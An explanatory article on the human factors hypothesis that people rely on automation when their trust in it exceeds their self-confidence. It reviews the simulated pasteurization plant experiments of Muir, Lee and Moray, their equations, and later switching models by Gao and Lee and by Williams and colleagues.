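# Trust relative to self-confidence as a predictor of reliance on automation

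## The claim and the three things it connects

Automation is technology that selects information, makes decisions or controls a process, often doing work that a person used to do. Examples include autopilots, alarms, route planners and programs that suggest a diagnosis. Most of them leave the person some choice. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot, and a driver can ignore a suggested turn. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have tried for decades to predict these choices. They could look at how much people trust the machine or, less obviously, at how that trust compares with people's confidence in doing the job alone.

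The claim is that people tend to hand a task to automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task by hand, and to keep the task when the reverse is true. An early source is Lee's (1992) doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, whose participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) call the idea the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis" in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*.

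Two operators might each run a pump that can be controlled automatically or by hand. Both rate their trust in the automatic controller at 7 out of 10, but one rates her confidence in running the pump by hand at 9, and the other rates his at 4. Based on trust alone, we would predict the same choice for both, presumably automatic, since 7 is fairly high. Subtracting self-confidence from trust gives −2 for her and +3 for him, so the comparison predicts that she will run the pump by hand and he will leave it on automatic. If a month of practice raised his self-confidence from 4 to 8, his difference would fall to −1, and the comparison would predict that he switches to manual control, even though neither the machine nor his trust in it had changed.

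### Two attitudes and a behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Much of the later literature takes its vocabulary from this review. The agent can be a person or a machine. Uncertainty and possible loss matter because someone who can check every output without effort, or who would not mind a failure, does not need trust.

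Lee and See call trust an attitude, borrowing a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator watches a controller hold the right temperature all week and forms a belief about it. She comes to feel that it will do the job, which is trust. She then intends to leave it on, and finally does so. Only this last step is reliance. Any step can fail to lead to the next. She may trust the controller but not intend to use it, because setting it up is a nuisance or because she thinks she can do better. Or she may intend to use it but run out of time to engage it.

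A much-cited definition from organisational research instead treats trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is closer to an intention, and some authors use the word for the behaviour itself. The difference matters here because if trusting a machine simply meant using it, trust would predict use perfectly by definition, and self-confidence could add nothing to the prediction. Lee and See similarly object that such definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and other influences on behaviour.

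Self-confidence is a person's belief in their own ability to do a particular task without the automation. Lee and See include it with trust among the attitudes that together form the intention to rely. Like trust, it can be badly wrong. Calibration is the usual term for how well either matches actual performance.

Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or following its advice. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, and many others call this "dependence" because Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), gave "reliance" a narrower meaning. For a warning system, Meyer separates compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is holding back when it stays silent. For example, leaving the building when a smoke detector goes off is compliance, while staying asleep because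 it has not gone off is reliance. The broad meaning is the useful one outside discussions of alarms.

People's behaviour is a poor guide to their attitudes. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that two people can make the same yes-or-no decision to rely on a system even if only one of them thinks it is trustworthy. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of studies of AI advice, add the case of someone who distrusts a system but has to use it anyway. A test of the claim therefore needs to measure trust, self-confidence and reliance separately.

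### Putting numbers on them

Researchers usually measure trust and self-confidence with rating scales. Patton reproduces four trust questions that go back to Lee's work with his supervisor, Neville Moray. They cover how predictable the system is from moment to moment, whether the person can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with future conditions, and "Overall, how much do you trust the system?" Self-confidence typically gets a single question, such as how confident the person is of completing the task without automation. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the methods, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) also describe physiological measures of trust, including neural ones, and warn that a rating reduces trust, which shifts over time and with context, to a single value.

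It is also hard to decide when to ask people about their trust. In one of her experiments, Patton asked after people had chosen whether to use the automation, so that the questions would not prime them to think about trust while choosing. But a rating given then may partly reflect the choice, or what happened after it.

If the claim is read literally, people switch from manual to automatic control when trust minus self-confidence rises above zero. This makes sense only if a 7 for trust means the same as a 7 for self-confidence. Wiczorek and Meyer tried to make the two comparable by measuring each with a single question on a five-point scale. Earlier work had often compared a long trust questionnaire with people's estimates of their own score. On a looser reading, people are more likely to use the automation as their trust increases relative to their self-confidence. The switch need not happen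 at zero, so equal ratings need not mean the same thing.

Neither reading escapes a statistical problem that Patton raises. Every rating contains some error, and subtracting one rating from another does not cancel it. If the errors in trust (T) and self-confidence (S) are independent, their variances add:

error variance of (T − S) = error variance of T + error variance of S

So the difference can be noisier than either rating alone. Patton instead asked for the comparison directly. Participants rated how much they agreed that the automation was better than they were at the task, and how much they agreed that they were better than the automation. She reversed the scoring of the second answer and averaged the two. This removes the subtraction, but it also slightly changes what is measured, from how people feel about each option to which one they think would perform better.

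Researchers can measure reliance from behaviour, without a questionnaire. When people can take over from the machine, researchers record how much of the time people leave it in automatic mode, or whether they switch it on. When the machine gives advice, researchers count how often people's answers agree with it. But people can agree with advice without relying on it. If an aid and a person each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% even if the person never looks at the advice. Raees and Papangelis also point out that agreement does not show whether the advice influenced anyone. A better measure, mentioned in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024), is how often people change their judgement when the aid contradicts it, which requires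 them to answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis analysed, 20 used a multi-step procedure like this.

### One task and one system

Both attitudes in the claim are narrow. Self-confidence here means confidence in running this pump by hand, today, and a person can feel thoroughly capable in life while doubting that they can do that. Psychologists sometimes measure the broader feeling as "general self-efficacy", but the claim makes no prediction from it. The label can be confusing, because the psychologist Albert Bandura defined self-efficacy as a belief about being able to carry out the actions that a given result requires, and Patton notes that researchers tend to regard it as more tied to context than self-confidence is. Her own self-efficacy question asked people how certain they were, from 0 to 100, that they could do the experimental task correctly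 without the aid, so it measured what is called self-confidence here.

People also differ in how readily they trust machines, or trust in general, before they have any experience of a particular system. Kohn and colleagues treat this propensity as a stable trait, distinct from both trust in a particular system and trusting behaviour, and note that its influence fades with experience. A person can be wary of automation in general and still rate their trust in one familiar controller at 9. Lee and See also distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in a single function or mode. An operator might trust the plant's heater control but not its pump control, and a single rating of "the automation" would hide that difference.

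A widely used scheme by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, which Patton summarises, divides trust into dispositional trust (the general tendency), learned trust (from experience with the system) and situational trust (from the circumstances of the moment). Self-confidence is one of the influences on situational trust in this scheme. That complicates the subtraction, since a change in self-confidence might change both ratings. Suppose a bad morning lowers the first operator's self-confidence from 9 to 6. If the controller now looks better to her by comparison and her trust rises from 7 to 8, her difference changes from −2 to +2. If the bad morning makes her think less of the whole plant and her trust drops to 4, the difference stays at −2 and the prediction does not change. Repeated ratings of both attitudes are needed to find out which of these happens.

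### Switching automation on and agreeing with it

Reliance can refer to two different behaviours. Some automation is always present, such as a wired-in alarm or a recommendation that appears on the screen unasked. Relying on it means going along with it, case by case. Other automation, like cruise control, has to be switched on, and reliance begins with that decision. Patton calls this kind "discretionary". The same person can show one behaviour without the other, for example by switching on an aid and then disregarding most of what it recommends.

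They also differ in what the person knows when choosing. A person looking at a recommendation can weigh it against their own view of that case, whereas a person deciding whether to switch automation on often has to commit before seeing what it will do, and may be committing for many cases. Overall attitudes, such as trust and self-confidence, therefore seem likely to have more influence on the second decision.

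Lee and See observe that people can watch a display that highlights possible targets even when they don't rely on it, but an operator who has taken over a pump cannot see how the automatic controller would have handled it. Low trust can therefore persist, because the operator never sees evidence that might raise it. Low self-confidence should persist in a similar way if an operator always leaves the pump on automatic, because she learns nothing new about her own skill.

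For these reasons, a result from one kind of automation may not apply to the other. Patton reviewed earlier work on both kinds and found that results differed between the two on whether people rely more on automation when a task is harder.

### Misuse, disuse and what trust leaves open

Relying on automation too much or too little can cause accidents and waste. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), gave the field its standard terms for these problems. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation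 system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

Studies of AI advice use finer-grained terms. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which lets researchers count errors case by case. But a person who follows every recommendation from an aid that is right 80 times in 100 will over-rely 20 times and still do better than if they worked alone and were right 70 times.

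If the claim is right, misplaced self-confidence can cause misuse and disuse, just as misplaced trust can. Suppose the automatic controller runs the pump better than the first operator does. Her decision to work by hand is then disuse, although a trust rating of 7 doesn't suggest distrust. Advertising the controller's reliability would change her choice only if it raised her trust above 9, and honest feedback about her own results might work faster. Similarly, if the second operator is better at the job than he thinks, he will misuse the controller without trusting it too much. Comparing trust with self-confidence predicts what people will choose, but whether they choose well depends on how the person and the machine actually perform.

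Trust still matters, but Lee and See write that it "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". The second half of that claim has held up well. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, describe the average correlation between the two across people as quite low. Lee and See consider self-confidence a particularly important additional factor, but they also list workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and the wish to experiment with it. For example, an operator whose trust exceeds his self-confidence by three points may still work by hand if setting up the controller would take longer than doing the job. Parasuraman and Riley thought that interactions among such factors, together with large differences between individuals, made the use of automation hard to predict.

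## The pasteurization plant experiments

The claim about trust and self-confidence grew out of experiments in which people ran a simulated milk pasteurization plant. They could switch between automatic and manual control as they worked, so researchers could track their attitudes alongside their use of the automation. Muir ran the first of these experiments as a doctoral student in Moray's group in Toronto, and Lee later extended her work. Muir's main experimental paper did not come out until 1996, after Lee and Moray had published theirs.

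### Muir's plant

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt Muir's plant in software about three decades later. (This is not the Lee who wrote the 1992 dissertation.) Raw milk flowed into a main vat and then to a heater. A three-way valve sorted the heated milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85°C went to the output vat, hotter milk burned and went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the main vat. The operator's job was to pasteurize as much milk as possible. In manual mode, the operator typed a target for the pump. In automatic mode, the pump matched its rate to the milk coming in. The operator also had to set the flow and temperature of the steam that heated the milk.

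In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) reported two experiments with this kind of plant. Operators rated their trust in the pump's response, in its display and in the pump overall, on scales from none at all to extremely high. Trust had a high positive correlation with use of the automatic pump, and operators preferred to work by hand when they did not trust it. They also watched the automation less closely when they trusted it more.

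Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust could also spread. In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review of trust research for European air traffic management, Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) describe how a poor display lowered trust in the same pump's control system, which was working properly. Muir and Moray found that distrust did not spread to an independent component or to other systems. An operator might therefore take manual control of a working pump because of its poor display but leave the rest of the plant on automatic.

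Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops has not replicated so well. They expected operators to base their trust first on how predictable the machine was, then on its dependability, and finally on faith in how it would cope with new situations, but they found the reverse order. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, from 2021, and records it as failed. The disputed result concerns what trust is based on at different stages, so it has little bearing on whether trust correlates with use.

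On Muir and Moray's evidence, a researcher who wanted to predict use would have had little reason to ask about self-confidence.

### Lee and Moray's version

Lee and Moray let operators delegate more of the work, using three automatic controllers for the pumps and the heater. Operators chose between automatic and manual control, and their goal was still to produce as much properly heated milk as possible. After each trial, they rated their trust on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

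The experimenters then introduced faults into parts of the plant. Raeth and Reising (1998) describe these faults in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts Lee and Moray's equations to fighter cockpits. A fault made the plant deliver more or less than the operator had asked for. If someone set a pump to 14, for example, a 20% fault would make it deliver about 11.2 or 16.8. The faults averaged 15, 20, 30 or 35%, and Lee and Moray coded these sizes as 1, 2, 3 and 4 for their analysis. Moray later explained that the error varied randomly around each average, so operators saw the pump's output fluctuate as well as miss its target.

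The first experiment, which Lee and Moray published in 1992, asked what makes trust rise and fall. They used a time-series method that predicts a rating from its own past and from other things measured along the way. Raeth and Reising reproduce the result:

trust now = 0.570 × previous trust
− 0.740 × current fault + (0.740 × 0.400) × previous fault
+ 0.062 × current performance − (0.062 × 0.210) × previous performance

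"Previous" means one six-minute step earlier. Performance is scored from 0 to 100, as the combined result of operator and automation in percent of the best result the plant could achieve.

The first term is inertia, as people carry 57% of their previous trust rating into the next trial. The second term lowers trust by 0.74 points for each step in the fault code, or by almost 3 points for the largest fault. Performance has a coefficient of only 0.062 but a much longer scale, and a 48-point fall in performance would lower trust by about as much as the largest fault does.

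The previous-fault term raises trust, which offsets part of the loss that the first term carries forward. A fault lowers trust when it happens, and the first term alone would leave 57% of that loss one trial later. The previous-fault term cancels 40% of the original loss, leaving 17%. By the same arithmetic, 36% of the effect of a change in performance remains after one trial. According to the equation, then, trust recovers faster after a brief fault than after a bad result.

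If performance holds at 80 and no faults occur, the equation settles at a trust rating of about 9.1. A 30% fault that lasts one trial and leaves performance unchanged would lower trust to 6.9, and trust would recover to 8.7 on the next trial. If the fault continues, trust settles at about 6.0. If the continuing fault also lowers performance by 20 points on the first trial, before the operator learns to compensate, trust drops to 5.7, recovers to 6.1 and stays near 6. Jieun Lee reports roughly this pattern from the 1992 experiment. Trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault continued, but did not return to its old level.

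Lee and Moray went back only one step because, as Moray told Raeth and Reising, ratings and events from two or three steps earlier did not improve the fit. Older events still have a small effect on predicted trust, because each trust rating depends partly on the one before. But a controller's good performance last week does little to limit the loss of trust after a fault this morning.

### Why trust needed a partner

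An equation for trust does not predict whether operators will use the automation. In the 1992 data, the correlation between trust and use across 18 operators was reportedly about −0.2, so those who trusted the controllers more used them slightly less, if anything. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.3, which is too wide to show that trust discourages use but makes a strong positive correlation across these operators unlikely.

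This need not contradict Muir and Moray. Each operator's use of the automation can rise and fall with their trust, even if operators who trust it more than others do use it less. The invented figures below show each operator's trust rating and percentage of time on automatic before and after a fault in the automation.

| Operator | Trust | Self-confidence | Difference | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
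| A, before | 8 | 9 | −1 | 40% |
| A, after | 5 | 9 | −4 | 10% |
| B, before | 5 | 1 | +4 | 90% |
| B, after | 2 | 1 | +1 | 60% |

Both operators lose three points of trust and cut their use of the automation by 30 percentage points, so trust and use are perfectly correlated within each person. Across all four rows, however, the correlation is −0.24, because A trusts the automation more but has far more confidence in working by hand. Trust minus self-confidence predicts use exactly in every row, at 50% plus 10 percentage points for each point of difference.

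After examining how operators responded to faults, Lee and Moray proposed that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on both operators' trust in the automatic controllers and their self-confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

### The equation for use

To test this, they needed both trust and self-confidence to vary. If only the automation failed, most of the change would be in trust, and self-confidence would have little chance to show any effect. Their 1994 study, published under the same title as Lee's dissertation, therefore included faults that disturbed manual control as well as faults in automatic control. Operators rated both their trust and their self-confidence.

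Lee and Moray used logit curves to describe how use changed with the trust-confidence difference. A logit curve is S-shaped and converts any difference, however large, into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability of automatic control = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × difference))

Here b sets how steep the curve is, and a shifts it sideways. With illustrative values of a = 0 and b = 1, an operator whose trust and self-confidence ratings are equal has a 50% chance of using the automation. A trust rating 2 points above self-confidence raises the chance to 88%, and one 2 points below lowers it to 12%. If a is −1 instead, equal ratings give a 27% chance, and trust must exceed self-confidence by 1 point for the chance to reach 50%. A very steep curve approximates a threshold at which the operator switches over all at once.

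The curve has no memory, so two operators with the same ratings and the same values of a and b get the same prediction whatever they were doing a moment ago. The time-series equation in the 1994 paper adds the past. In words, it is:

use now = weight × previous use + weight × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias + random variation

Use is the percentage of control that the operator gives to the automation. Individual bias is a person's lasting preference for automatic or manual control, regardless of their current ratings. The random term covers everything else that changes use from one trial to the next.

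Suppose, using invented weights, that previous use has a weight of 0.5, each point of difference (trust minus self-confidence) adds 5 percentage points, and the bias is 20. An operator who rates her trust at 7 and her self-confidence at 5 has a difference of +2. If she has been using the automation 60% of the time, the equation gives 30 + 10 + 20 = 60, so her use stays the same. If a fault then lowers her trust to 4, the difference becomes −1.

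| Trial | Half of previous use | 5 × difference | Bias | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 30 | +10 | 20 | 60% |
| First after trust falls | 30 | −5 | 20 | 45% |
| Second | 22.5 | −5 | 20 | 37.5% |
| Third | 18.75 | −5 | 20 | 33.75% |
| Eventually | 15 | −5 | 20 | 30% |

The operator's attitude changes in one step, but her behaviour takes several trials to adjust. In the first trial she still uses the automation almost half of the time despite rating her own ability higher, so a researcher who looked only at that trial might conclude that comparing trust with self-confidence does not predict reliance. The effect would be clear by the fourth or fifth trial.

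A colleague with the same ratings but a bias of 30 would settle at 80% before the fault and 50% after it, 20 percentage points above her in both cases. The bias also moves the point at which automatic and manual control are equally likely. Her use of automation settles at 50% when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by one point, while his does so when his trust is one point below his self-confidence. Both fit the looser reading of the claim, but neither settles at 50% when trust equals self-confidence.

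### What the good fit includes

Lee found that the model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three automatic controllers, which is impressive for a model of people's choices. However, these percentages are for the whole model, including previous use and individual bias, and those two terms can produce a good fit with little contribution from the rest of the model.

When something changes slowly, its previous value is nearly always a strong predictor of its next one. If use of the automation on one trial correlates at 0.8 with use on the next, then previous use alone explains 64% of the variance, without any ratings of trust or self-confidence. That is already within the reported range. At a correlation of 0.9, previous use would explain 81%.

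Individual bias can also make a model's fit misleading. If one operator's use of automation alternates between 85% and 95%, and another's between 5% and 15%, their two averages account for more than 98% of the variance in their combined data. A model containing only those averages would fit the data closely but predict none of the changes either operator made.

The previous-use term captures more than habit, because earlier attitudes helped to produce earlier use. In the worked example, a lasting one-point change in the difference between trust and self-confidence shifts use by 5 percentage points immediately and by 10 eventually, and the second 5 come entirely through previous use. The term may also reflect unmeasured influences. An operator who finds the heater tiring to run by hand will probably find it tiring on the next trial too, so her steady use of the automatic controller would look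 like habit.

Fitting the model with and without the trust-confidence difference would separate these contributions by showing how much worse the fit is without it. The range of 60.9% to 86.5% does not show whether the difference plays a large or small role.

Lee's third experiment is better evidence because it tested the idea again with different faults. A model based on trust and self-confidence still described how operators used the automation. Operators' biases also corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation, so the bias term does more than improve the model's fit. Some people seem to start out inclined towards or against automation, and this inclination still affects what they do once they know a particular plant.

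The subtraction also gives trust and self-confidence equal weight. Raeth and Reising suggested weighting them separately, since the two might not balance in this way. When they applied the equation to pilots, they also had to choose a weight for each term. For an imagined experienced pilot, they used 0.80 for the difference between trust and self-confidence and 0.10 for bias, the pilot's general attitude to automation. For an inexperienced pilot, they used 0.33 and 0.57, on the view that someone unsure of their abilities would be guided more by that general attitude. Previous use got 0.10 in both cases. They had yet to test these weights with pilots, but under them a loss of trust sharply changes the experienced pilot's predicted use, while the inexperienced pilot's depends more on general attitude than on the difference between trust and self-confidence.

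### Holding on to manual control

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when disturbances affected their ability to control the plant by hand. Most continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. If operators had simply compared their trust with their self-confidence, they should have switched as readily in either direction.

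Lee and Moray concluded that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. Effort does not explain this bias, because engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as giving a manual command. Lee and Moray worried that, in practice, people may be good at taking over from a faulty automatic controller but poor at switching to a working one when they are struggling themselves.

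Part of the asymmetry may come from the faults themselves. An operator whose automatic controller could not work had little choice but to take over, whereas one struggling with manual control could always try again. But this cannot explain why some operators kept controlling the plant by hand until it failed, when they could have switched to automatic control with a few keystrokes.

Whether the operators' persistence with manual control contradicts the claim depends on how their self-confidence changed. Suppose an operator rates her trust at 6 and her self-confidence at 8, and a bad run by hand lowers her self-confidence to 7. The difference has moved towards automation, from −2 to −1, but it is still negative, so even the literal form of the claim predicts that she stays on manual. Inertia and a bias towards manual control would keep her there longer. Her persistence would count strongly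 against the claim only if her trust had risen well above her self-confidence and she still refused to switch.

An operator's self-confidence might not fall after a bad run. According to Kelly and colleagues, poor reliability strongly lowers trust, but whether it affects self-confidence depends on how easily operators can tell their own effect on the plant from the automation's. If an operator blames the pump, she has no reason to think less of her own skill, but she may trust the automatic controller less because it uses the same pump.

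Kelly and colleagues describe later experiments by Lewandowsky's group, also with a simulated process plant, in which faults in the automation lowered people's self-confidence as well as their trust. Both recovered when the automation ran without faults. When both ratings fall equally, trust alone would predict a move to manual control, but trust relative to self-confidence would not.

Lee's fourth experiment examined what operators monitored. They checked automation more often when they did not trust it, as Muir and Moray had also found. An operator can therefore leave a controller on automatic but still distrust it, and a record of time spent on automatic would not show this. The experiment also found that some sequences of checks were typical of poor performance.

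### A few operators and one plant

All of these experiments used small samples. Jieun Lee's sample of 12 students was larger than Muir and Moray's, and the awkward correlation in the 1992 experiment came from 18 people. Each operator supplied a series of ratings and choices over repeated trials, which is enough to study how one person's use of automation follows changes in their attitudes. The data are much less useful for studying how people differ, or how common a strong preference for manual control is, because 18 operators provide only 18 individual biases however many trials they complete.

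Lee's four experiments also used the same simulated pasteurization plant. The third varied the faults to test whether the model holds for different kinds of failure, but it could not show whether the model applies to a different job. Raeth and Reising note that the operators in the original experiments were inexperienced. They also report a comment from Victor Riley, who ran his own studies of when people use automation, that the plant moved much more slowly than military flying and required more discrete decisions. Operators had six minutes between ratings, which gave them time to think about whether to switch. Raeth and Reising's combat scenario updated every 12 seconds, and they conceded that the equation would be more accurate at its original pace.

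Experiments with the same plant may give different results with different people. Jieun Lee found that engineering students in Japan used the automatic pump more than Muir and Moray's operators had, and attributed the difference to the decades between the studies. In Lee and Moray's equation, that could be a shift in bias. If so, weights estimated from a few operators around 1990 might predict too little use of automation today, even if people still compare trust with self-confidence in the same way.

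## Models of when an operator switches

Lee and Moray's 1994 equation predicts how much of a trial an operator will spend on automatic control, but not when the operator will switch modes. Gao and Lee modelled the timing of these switches in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (2006). They started from decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a person's preference drifts towards one option or another as they consider the possible outcomes, and they choose once the preference is strong enough. The original theory covers single choices. Operators choose repeatedly, and each choice affects what they see next, so Gao and Lee extended the theory to sequences of choices.

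### From capability to preference

The model starts with two capabilities. C_A is how well the automation can do the job at a given moment, and C_M is how well the operator can do it by hand. A fault in either kind of control lowers its capability. The operator cannot observe these values directly, so she has a belief about each, B_A and B_M. While she can see evidence of a capability, her belief moves towards it:

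belief now = previous belief + (previous capability − previous belief) / b₁

Here b₁ describes how clearly the display conveys the evidence. If b₁ is 1, her belief jumps straight to the true value. If it is 10, her belief closes a tenth of the gap at each step. When she has no evidence, her belief drifts back to where it started:

belief now = previous belief + (initial belief − previous belief) / b₀

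A large b₀ makes this drift slow. Trust (T) and self-confidence (SC) then follow the two beliefs with a delay:

T now = (1 − s) × previous T + s × B_A + noise

SC now = (1 − s) × previous SC + s × B_M + noise

The update rate s lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means high inertia. The noise is random with variance σ² and covers everything else that affects the two attitudes, such as where the operator's attention is.

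An operator's preference for automatic control, P, is her trust in the automation minus her self-confidence (P = T − SC), and it starts at a value z that reflects her initial bias. She switches from automatic to manual control only when P falls below −θ, and from manual to automatic only when P rises above +θ. Between these thresholds, she stays in her current mode. Many thermostats work in a similar way, turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't keep switching on and off around 20.

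### A switch worked by hand

Gao and Lee set s to 0.5 and θ to 0.27. If we leave out the noise and assume that beliefs always equal the true capabilities, the equations reduce to:

P now = 0.5 × previous P + 0.5 × (C_A − C_M)

Suppose the automation's capability is 0.9 and the operator's is 0.6, so P starts at 0.3. A fault then cuts the automation's capability to 0.1 for two steps, after which it returns to 0.9.

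| Step | C_A − C_M | Trust | Self-confidence | P | Mode chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +0.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 | automatic |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | automatic |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | manual |
| 3 | +0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | manual |
| 4 | +0.3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 | manual |
| 5 | +0.3 | 0.825 | 0.60 | +0.225 | manual |
| 6 | +0.3 | 0.863 | 0.60 | +0.263 | manual |
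| 7 | +0.3 | 0.881 | 0.60 | +0.281 | automatic |

At step 1 the operator already has more confidence in herself than trust in the automation, but she leaves it on. At steps 4 to 6 she trusts the automation more than herself but still works by hand. Her ratings therefore don't match her choice of mode at four of the seven steps, even though her choices depend only on the difference between trust and self-confidence.

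She leaves the automation after two steps but takes five to return, because a capability difference of −0.5 is far beyond the lower threshold, while +0.3 is only just beyond the upper one. She would have returned in two steps if the difference had recovered to +0.5, but never if it had recovered only to +0.25, even though the automation would have been better at the job than she was.

### The test on 24 operators

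Gao and Lee compared the model with data from an experiment by See. Twenty-four people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Some heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and the others heard unrelated noise. Faults disturbed automatic control on one day and manual control on another. The order of the faults varied between participants, so the two types of sound and two orders made four conditions. Every trial began in automatic mode, and operators could switch modes at any time.

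Operators spent nearly all of a trial on automatic control or nearly none of it. The simulated operators behaved in the same way, and the model explained 74%, 77%, 77% and 79% of the variance in the four conditions. Gao and Lee also changed one setting at a time to see how the fit would suffer. These are their results for the condition with the informative sound and manual faults first:

| Setting | Variance explained |
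|---|---|
| Chosen values | 79% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Very high threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
| No noise (σ² = 0) | 48% |
| Display conveys almost nothing (b₁ = 100) | 35% |
| Attitudes ignore capability (s = 0) | 38% |
| Attitudes have no inertia (s = 1) | 77% |

The model depends heavily on the threshold. Simulated operators swap modes constantly without one and never change their first choice if it is very high. Inertia in trust and self-confidence matters much less, since removing it lowers the model's performance by only two percentage points. An operator may therefore stick with a mode even though her trust and self-confidence change quickly, because they don't change enough to make her switch.

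The threshold and the noise also produce the S-shaped curve that Lee and Moray had used to describe their operators. When Gao and Lee plotted simulated use against the difference between trust and self-confidence, a logit curve fitted it almost perfectly. Simulated operators with equal trust and self-confidence have about a 61% chance of using the automation on that curve, because Gao and Lee gave them a bias towards it. They added the bias because See's operators had favoured automation, unlike the operators in 1992 who kept to manual control. See's trials all began on automatic, and a threshold tends to keep people in the mode they start in, so some of the apparent bias in See's operators could come from the procedure.

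These percentages measure how well the model can reproduce the data, but not how well it would predict the behavior of new operators. Gao and Lee chose some parameter values by searching for a good fit to the same data, and they used different values of b₁ and σ² for the two sound conditions. They acknowledged that a good fit was not enough and asked for tests on other tasks.

The simulated attitudes also correlated with the operators' own ratings, at between 0.73 and 0.90 for trust and at least 0.82 for self-confidence in all but one condition. The self-confidence correlation in that condition was 0.47, largely because one participant's self-confidence collapsed when the fault began.

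### Choices that hide the alternative

In the worked example, the operator could see the automation recover while she was working by hand, but Lee and See had pointed out that operators often can't see this with a pump controller. Gao and Lee call automation mode-independent if people can judge it without using it, and mode-dependent if they can judge it only by using it.

Suppose the operator in the example can judge the automation only while it is on. When she takes over at step 2, she believes its capability is 0.1. From then on, the automation is as good as it ever was, but her belief can only drift back towards its initial value of 0.9. If b₀ is 50, a value that Gao and Lee tried, P takes more than 160 steps to pass the threshold again, compared with five when she could watch the recovery. If her initial belief had been 0.8, P would level off at 0.2 and, without noise, she would never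 switch back to the automation.

Gao and Lee's simulations gave a similar result. Operators behaved the same way with both types of automation until the faults ended. After that, those who could watch the automation tended to return to it, while those who could not were more likely to keep working by hand. This might explain why trust and use recovered quickly after faults in some experiments but not in others. The idea cannot be tested with See's data, because every trial began on automatic, so every operator saw the automation working again.

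An operator's low self-confidence can last in the same way if she always leaves the plant on automatic. Her record would show a steady preference for automation, even if that preference rested on one bad manual run months ago. A few compulsory manual trials would give her recent evidence about both modes and show whether she still preferred automation.

### When trust and self-confidence affect each other

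Gao and Lee's model updates trust and self-confidence separately. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) presents a model in which each can affect the other. The model puts a person in one of four states, combining high or low trust with high or low self-confidence. These states are hidden, so the researchers infer them from what people choose and how confident they say they are. After each round of a task, the person may move to another state. The probability of each move depends on their current state, whether their performance improved or worsened, and how the automation was set.

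The data came from 340 people who played an online game in which they steered a penguin past six obstacles as quickly as they could. Before each of ten rounds, they chose whether to turn on an "automation assistant", which only multiplied their mouse movements by a fixed factor between 0.7 and 1.5. This could help or hinder them, depending on how they steered. The factor changed after the fifth round. After every round, players rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100.

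Williams and colleagues estimated these probabilities of turning the assistant on:

| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | 50% | 89% |

In the model, people with high trust and low self-confidence use the assistant about half the time, and people who are high on both use it far more. If people simply compared trust with self-confidence, the first group would use it most. Williams and colleagues conclude that trust guides the choice when people are self-confident, and that people who lack self-confidence behave less predictably.

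The left-hand column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Williams and colleagues trained the model without the trust ratings and labelled its states afterwards, relying partly on the known tendency of people with more trust to use automation more. But the two low-confidence states have almost the same rate of use, so that tendency is little help in telling which of them is "high trust". The players' own ratings show a more familiar pattern, with high use when rated trust was high. Among players with low trust, those with low self-confidence were 12% more likely to use the assistant, as the claim predicts.

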